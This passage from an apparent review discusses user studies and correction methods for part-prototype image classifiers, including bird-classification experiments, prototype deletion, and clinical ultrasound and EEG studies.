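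Grad-CAM's 71.2 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because the maps revealed which species the network had chosen, and on correctly classified photographs that species is also the correct answer. When the network was wrong, people who saw Grad-CAM maps picked the correct species only 26.4 per cent of the time, about as often as by guessing. But when the researchers asked them which species the network had chosen, they were right 53.6 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues do not report a figure for ProtoPNet on photographs it got wrong, so its 54.5 per cent may have the same cause.

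With ProtoTree, participants made the tree's last two decisions by judging whether each prototype was present in the photograph. They scored 33.8 per cent, which corresponds to agreeing with the tree about 58 per cent of the time at each step if the two judgements were independent. Guessing would give 50 per cent at each step. Participants scored 86.5 per cent on questions about a simple decision tree, so they had trouble seeing the resemblance that the network had found rather than following the tree.

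Participants also rated how similar each prototype was to the matched region. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the rank correlation was −0.25 in one task (p = 0.49) and −0.52 in the other (p = 0.12), neither significantly different from zero. These results are consistent with Hoffmann and colleagues' finding that the network's similarity need not match a person's, but the negative correlations are weaker evidence for it than they appear. Their p-values are what a calculation on about ten data points would give, and with so few, the correlation of −0.25 is compatible with a true correlation of about 0.4.

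People liked having explanations even though the explanations had hardly helped them to detect mistakes. They would prefer a network without explanations only if it were at least 6.2 per cent more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 per cent more accurate for a high-risk use.

The displays were much simpler than the networks' real explanations. For ProtoPNet, participants saw the matched pairs of patches but not the similarity scores or the weights, because pilot studies had shown that these were too much for people. Without them, a person can't follow the sum that produces the classification, so the experiment tests whether resemblance alone is convincing. ProtoTree's full tree has 511 decision points, but participants saw only one path through it. The participants were laypeople with little knowledge of machine learning, and Kim and colleagues would have preferred bird experts using the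 system for a real purpose.

### Guessing what the network decided

In *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, Davoodi and colleagues object to several of HIVE's choices. HIVE grouped the prototypes by species and hid their scores, although ProtoPNet compares an image with all the prototypes at once and uses the scores to classify it. Participants gave ratings on a fine scale, which different people interpret differently. HIVE also marked regions with ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can include part of the bird even when the network responded to the background.

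They ran their own experiments on Mechanical Turk with six prototype networks and ACE, using images of birds, cars, and a set of cats, dogs and their wild relatives. They outlined the area where the activation was above 70 per cent instead of drawing rectangles. Workers first had to pass a qualification test. They tested separately whether a prototype shows a relevant part of the object, whether it resembles the region it matched, and whether a person can work out the network's decision from its ten strongest prototypes. The table gives the percentage of positive or correct answers.

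| Method | Prototype acceptable | Match looks similar | Decision guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 65.5 | 40.4 | 96.0 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 60.3 | 35.0 | 89.9 |
| SPARROW | 51.8 | 36.7 | 85.4 |
| TesNet | 95.2 | 43.0 | 92.9 |
| ProtoPool | 61.1 | 31.7 | 48.8 |
| ProtoTree | 89.6 | 35.0 | – |
| ACE | 53.3 | 30.6 | – |

A clear prototype evidently doesn't guarantee a clear match. People accepted nine out of ten of ProtoTree's prototypes but saw a likeness in only about a third of its matches. The similarity figures may be somewhat too low, because workers judged two matches side by side and the instructions began by asking for the closer one. Workers could also answer "Both", but they could still pass over an acceptable match because the other was closer. This affects every method in the same way, however, and none reached 50 per cent.

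People may have achieved the high scores in the last column without using the pictures. Each of the ten prototypes was shown with its species number and a confidence relative to the strongest match. If seven of the ten belong to species 12, a person can answer "12" from the numbers alone. ProtoPool's prototypes each belong to several species, so this shortcut doesn't work, and accuracy fell to 48.8 per cent. The experiment still supports the claim that people can read the final sum (premise 1).

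Davoodi and colleagues also excluded every image that the network would have classified differently using only its ten strongest prototypes. For ProtoPool on birds, this excludes 88 per cent of decisions. Even with 100 of its 202 prototypes, ProtoPool reached its original decision only 39 per cent of the time.

In tests done while preparing the experiments, TesNet classified the animals with about 88 per cent accuracy using just one prototype for each of the seven classes, but the matched regions looked very unlike the prototypes. A classification is correct as long as the right prototype is closer than the other six, even if it is still far from the matched region.

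### Later studies

*DisParQ* (October 2026) adapted HIVE's approach to a network that learns part prototypes without labels. Three groups of 40 people tried to predict in which region of a new picture the network would find a prototype. The odds of a correct answer were 1.5 times as high with this network as with PIP-Net. If people were right half the time with PIP-Net, they would be right 60 per cent of the time with the new network. On PartImageNet, a more varied collection of pictures, people gave the prototypes of all three methods compared similarly low ratings for consistency.

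Predicting where a prototype will match is a different skill from noticing that the answer is wrong. In a study reported in *EPIC* (2025), which extracts prototypes from a frozen classifier, people judged whether predictions were right. For both birds and ImageNet photographs, they recognised correct predictions significantly more often than chance but had difficulty identifying wrong ones. HIVE found the same pattern with older prototypes.

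*Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a more encouraging result, from a study of a simulated racing car. One group of 25 people saw prototypes of the situations behind the car's decisions, and another group of 25 was told only that the car had trained on millions of simulations. The first group was better at anticipating when the car would fail, though no more confident overall. They used the prototypes to find out what the system had learned, then applied that knowledge to new situations. In HIVE, by contrast, people judged each prediction by an explanation the network had produced to support it, and even a wrong prediction comes with its best-matching pictures.

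### Removing a prototype

Prototypes are convenient for engineers to repair because each one has its own weights. The simplest correction sets those weights to zero. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of medical imaging, describes how Nauta and colleagues did this with PIP-Net to switch off prototypes that responded to misleading clues, such as the coloured patches beside benign skin lesions. They also added such clues to pictures and checked how the predictions changed.

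Switching off one prototype removes the clue only if no other prototype carries it. The following calculation shows why a painless deletion can be a bad sign. Let $w^*$ be the last-layer weights with the lowest loss. Near this minimum, the loss is approximately

$$L(w) \approx L(w^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}(w-w^*)^{\top} H\,(w-w^*),$$

where the matrix $H$ describes how sharply the loss rises in each direction. All the weights whose loss is only slightly above the minimum lie in an ellipsoid around $w^*$. This is a small piece of Rudin's Rashomon set. To delete prototype $j$ without retraining the encoder, a program can look for a point in the ellipsoid where $w_j$ is zero. If it readjusts the other weights as well as possible, the loss rises by

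$$\frac{(w_j^*)^2}{2\,(H^{-1})_{jj}}.$$

Suppose two prototypes each have a weight of 1, and $H$ has ones on its diagonal and $\rho$ elsewhere. The value of $\rho$ is close to 1 if the two prototypes respond to nearly the same thing. Deleting the first prototype raises the loss by $(1-\rho^2)/2$ and changes the weight of the second to $1+\rho$.

| $\rho$ | Rise in loss | New weight of the other prototype |
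|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.095 | 1.9 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.99 |

Deleting one of two near-duplicate prototypes has almost no effect because the other still responds to the same features. If both respond to a branch behind the bird, the network relies on the branch as much as before. To remove that reliance, a person has to delete the whole group of near-duplicates, and ProtoPNet often has such groups.

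Further training can also bring back a deleted clue, because the clue still reduces the classification error. ProtoPDebug, which Elhadri and colleagues describe, deals with this by adding a term to the training loss. A person inspects the explanations and flags the prototypes that rest on a misleading clue. When training continues, the added term penalises the network for learning similar prototypes again.

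Another method learns people's preferences from their feedback on some of the prototypes, so that nobody has to examine thousands of them. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict what people would think of the rest. The method then uses these predictions to reweight the prototypes, select different ones and retrain the network.

Both methods assume that a person can tell what a prototype stands for. If one prototype responds to both beaks and branches, neither keeping it nor deleting it is right. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) proposes splitting such a prototype. In its user study, people decided whether a prototype was inconsistent. If they thought it was, they sorted its patches into two concepts, and the program made a new prototype from each. They then judged whether the new prototypes were more consistent than the old one.

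An expert can also guide the network during training, before it learns something wrong. To train a network that classifies breast lesions in mammograms, Barnett and colleagues used masks that mark the relevant area in each image, and penalised prototypes for responding to healthy tissue. This prevents some faults, but someone has to draw the masks.

### Whether corrections cost accuracy

Elhadri and colleagues warn that human feedback can lower accuracy when the features that help a network classify don't match people's intuitions. Malicious feedback could also corrupt the network. But crude deletions have often done little harm. Accuracy barely changed when Ming and colleagues revised the prototypes of their review classifier, and it fell by about one point when Schlinge and colleagues pruned ProtoPNet's background prototypes.

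Overall accuracy is a poor measure of whether a correction worked if the test pictures contain the same misleading clue as the training pictures. In Hoffmann and colleagues' experiment, for example, the network that relied on traces of compression looked accurate as long as the test pictures had them too. A successful correction should lower accuracy on pictures with the clue and raise it on pictures without it, so an engineer who checked only pictures with the clue would reject the correction.

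Le and colleagues suggest a test that avoids this mistake. Researchers add a known clue, such as a text marker, to the training pictures, count how often the prototypes respond to it, and measure accuracy after removing it. If nobody planted the clue, the test pictures have to come from another source, such as a different hospital.

### Ten clinicians and an ultrasound scan

In *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) tested whether experts make better decisions with an explanation than with the prediction alone. Nine sonographers, who carry out ultrasound scans, and one doctor training in obstetrics estimated the age of a fetus from an ultrasound picture of its head. Sonographers usually measure the head and look up the result in a growth chart, so nobody is trained to estimate age by eye.

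The researchers adapted ProtoPNet to the task. They divided the range from 13 to 42 weeks into 13 intervals, most of them about two weeks long, and let intervals share the 65 prototypes, because a fetus of 21 weeks looks much like one of 23. They also removed small weights from the last layer. Four displayed prototypes then accounted for 80 per cent of the network's reasoning on average, compared with 42 per cent before.

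Each clinician judged 65 pictures on three occasions, at least a day apart. The first time they worked alone, the second time they saw the network's estimate, and the third time they also saw the matching training pictures with heat maps. They rated their confidence from 1 to 5.

| | Average error (days) | Estimates within the network's interval (%) | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 23.5 | 35 | 3.18 |
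| With the network's estimate | 15.7 | 70 | 3.33 |
| With estimate and explanation | 14.3 | 73 | 3.39 |
| Network alone | 9.4 | – | – |

Seeing the network's estimate reduced clinicians' error by 7.8 days. Adding the explanation reduced it by another 1.4 days, which was not statistically significant. Clinicians would have been most accurate if they had always used the network's estimate.

The effect varied widely between clinicians. Six improved when they saw explanations, two of them by 7.1 days, and four got worse, two of them by more than 4 days. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the average effect, calculated from the ten individual changes, runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a deterioration of 1.7 days. The study is therefore too small to rule out a useful benefit. It also can't separate the effect of the explanations from that of practice, because clinicians always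 saw the explanations last.

Nicolson and colleagues measured how far people followed the network by a quantity called the weight of advice:

$$\frac{\text{first estimate} - \text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate} - \text{network's estimate}}.$$

If a clinician first estimates 20 weeks, the network estimates 24, and the clinician settles on 23, the weight is 3/4. The average weight was 0.65 with the network's estimate alone and 0.71 with explanations, which was again not a significant change.

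Following the network helps only when its estimate is more accurate than the clinician's, so the researchers also counted how often clinicians moved towards a more accurate estimate or ignored one that wasn't. This happened in 65.8 per cent of cases without explanations and 69.2 per cent with them, which isn't a significant difference either. Clinicians' confidence did rise significantly, but only by 0.06 points on the five-point scale.

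The clinicians' trust did not rise after they saw the explanations. Their agreement with the statement "I distrust the algorithm" went from 2.5 to 3.1 out of 5, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. By the end of the study, they were also less comfortable using machine learning for this task in their own practice.

The clinicians' comments suggest a reason. One could not understand why some explanations showed fetuses of quite different ages. Another complained that the highlighted boxes sometimes marked the back of the skull and sometimes the front, although the test picture showed the head in another position. A third lost interest in the network's estimates and stopped looking at them. The first two had reasonable grounds for trusting the network less, because they had seen matches that made no sense to them, but their errors still fell, by 2.8 and 0.2 days. The third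 clinician's error rose by 4.4 days. The network was much more accurate than the clinicians on this task, so ignoring it was likely to make their estimates worse.

Clinicians who said the explanations had helped them did tend to improve. Nothing the researchers knew about them beforehand, such as their age, experience or opinion of AI, predicted who they would be.

### A larger gain without a control

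An earlier medical study found a much bigger improvement. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built a prototype network that sorts intensive-care recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG) into seizures, four related patterns that may be harmful, and everything else. Some prototypes represent a mixture of two classes, because recordings often fall between two classes.

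Eight medical professionals, none of them EEG experts, classified 100 recordings twice, two weeks apart, with and without the network's help in varying order. All eight did better with help, and their average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 per cent. They also spent longer on each recording, 32 seconds instead of 25.

The help consisted of the predicted probabilities and a similar recording from the training data. There was no condition with probabilities alone, so the similar recording's contribution is unknown. The ultrasound study did have such a condition, and the prediction accounted for about 85 per cent of the total improvement. Barnett and colleagues describe their explanations as having "perfect fidelity", but they concede that a clinician must still guess how the network weighs features such as the height and spacing of the waves.

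### How far practice has got

Le and colleagues surveyed the use of prototypes in medical imaging and found 486 studies up to November 2026, more than four fifths of them from 2024 or later. Most of this work has little to do with explanation. Of the 101 studies they analysed in depth, 26 show people the parts or cases that an image matches. The others use prototypes for purposes such as learning from a few labelled scans, or letting hospitals train a network together without sharing images. None of the 27 studies on outlining organs or tumours offers this kind of explanation.

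Four of the 26 test whether their explanations are faithful, for example by deleting the most important part of a scan and checking whether the prediction changes. Two test their explanations with people. One is the ultrasound study, and the other had only two participants, a medical student and a layperson. The survey excludes signals such as EEG, so the full number of studies with medical readers is slightly higher. It also selected the 101 studies for new methods, so the proportions describe research designs, not what hospitals have installed.

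Outside medicine, interest may be falling. Elhadri and colleagues counted papers on part prototypes at 17 leading conferences and journals and found that the number rose until 2023, then fell in 2024 and 2025. They counted only papers that cite ProtoPNet, so they could have missed newer designs. Of the 53 papers, 45 propose methods, and they found none that tackles the obstacles to safe, practical use.

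Some researchers consider part-prototype networks less likely to be used than ordinary ones, partly for reasons unrelated to whether the explanations are true. Training involves several stages and many settings, predictions can be slower, and few designs include an interface that a non-specialist could use. Designers seldom ask the experts in a field what they need. Training the same design twice can produce different prototypes, so a clinician who has learned to read one version might have to learn to read the new one after an update.
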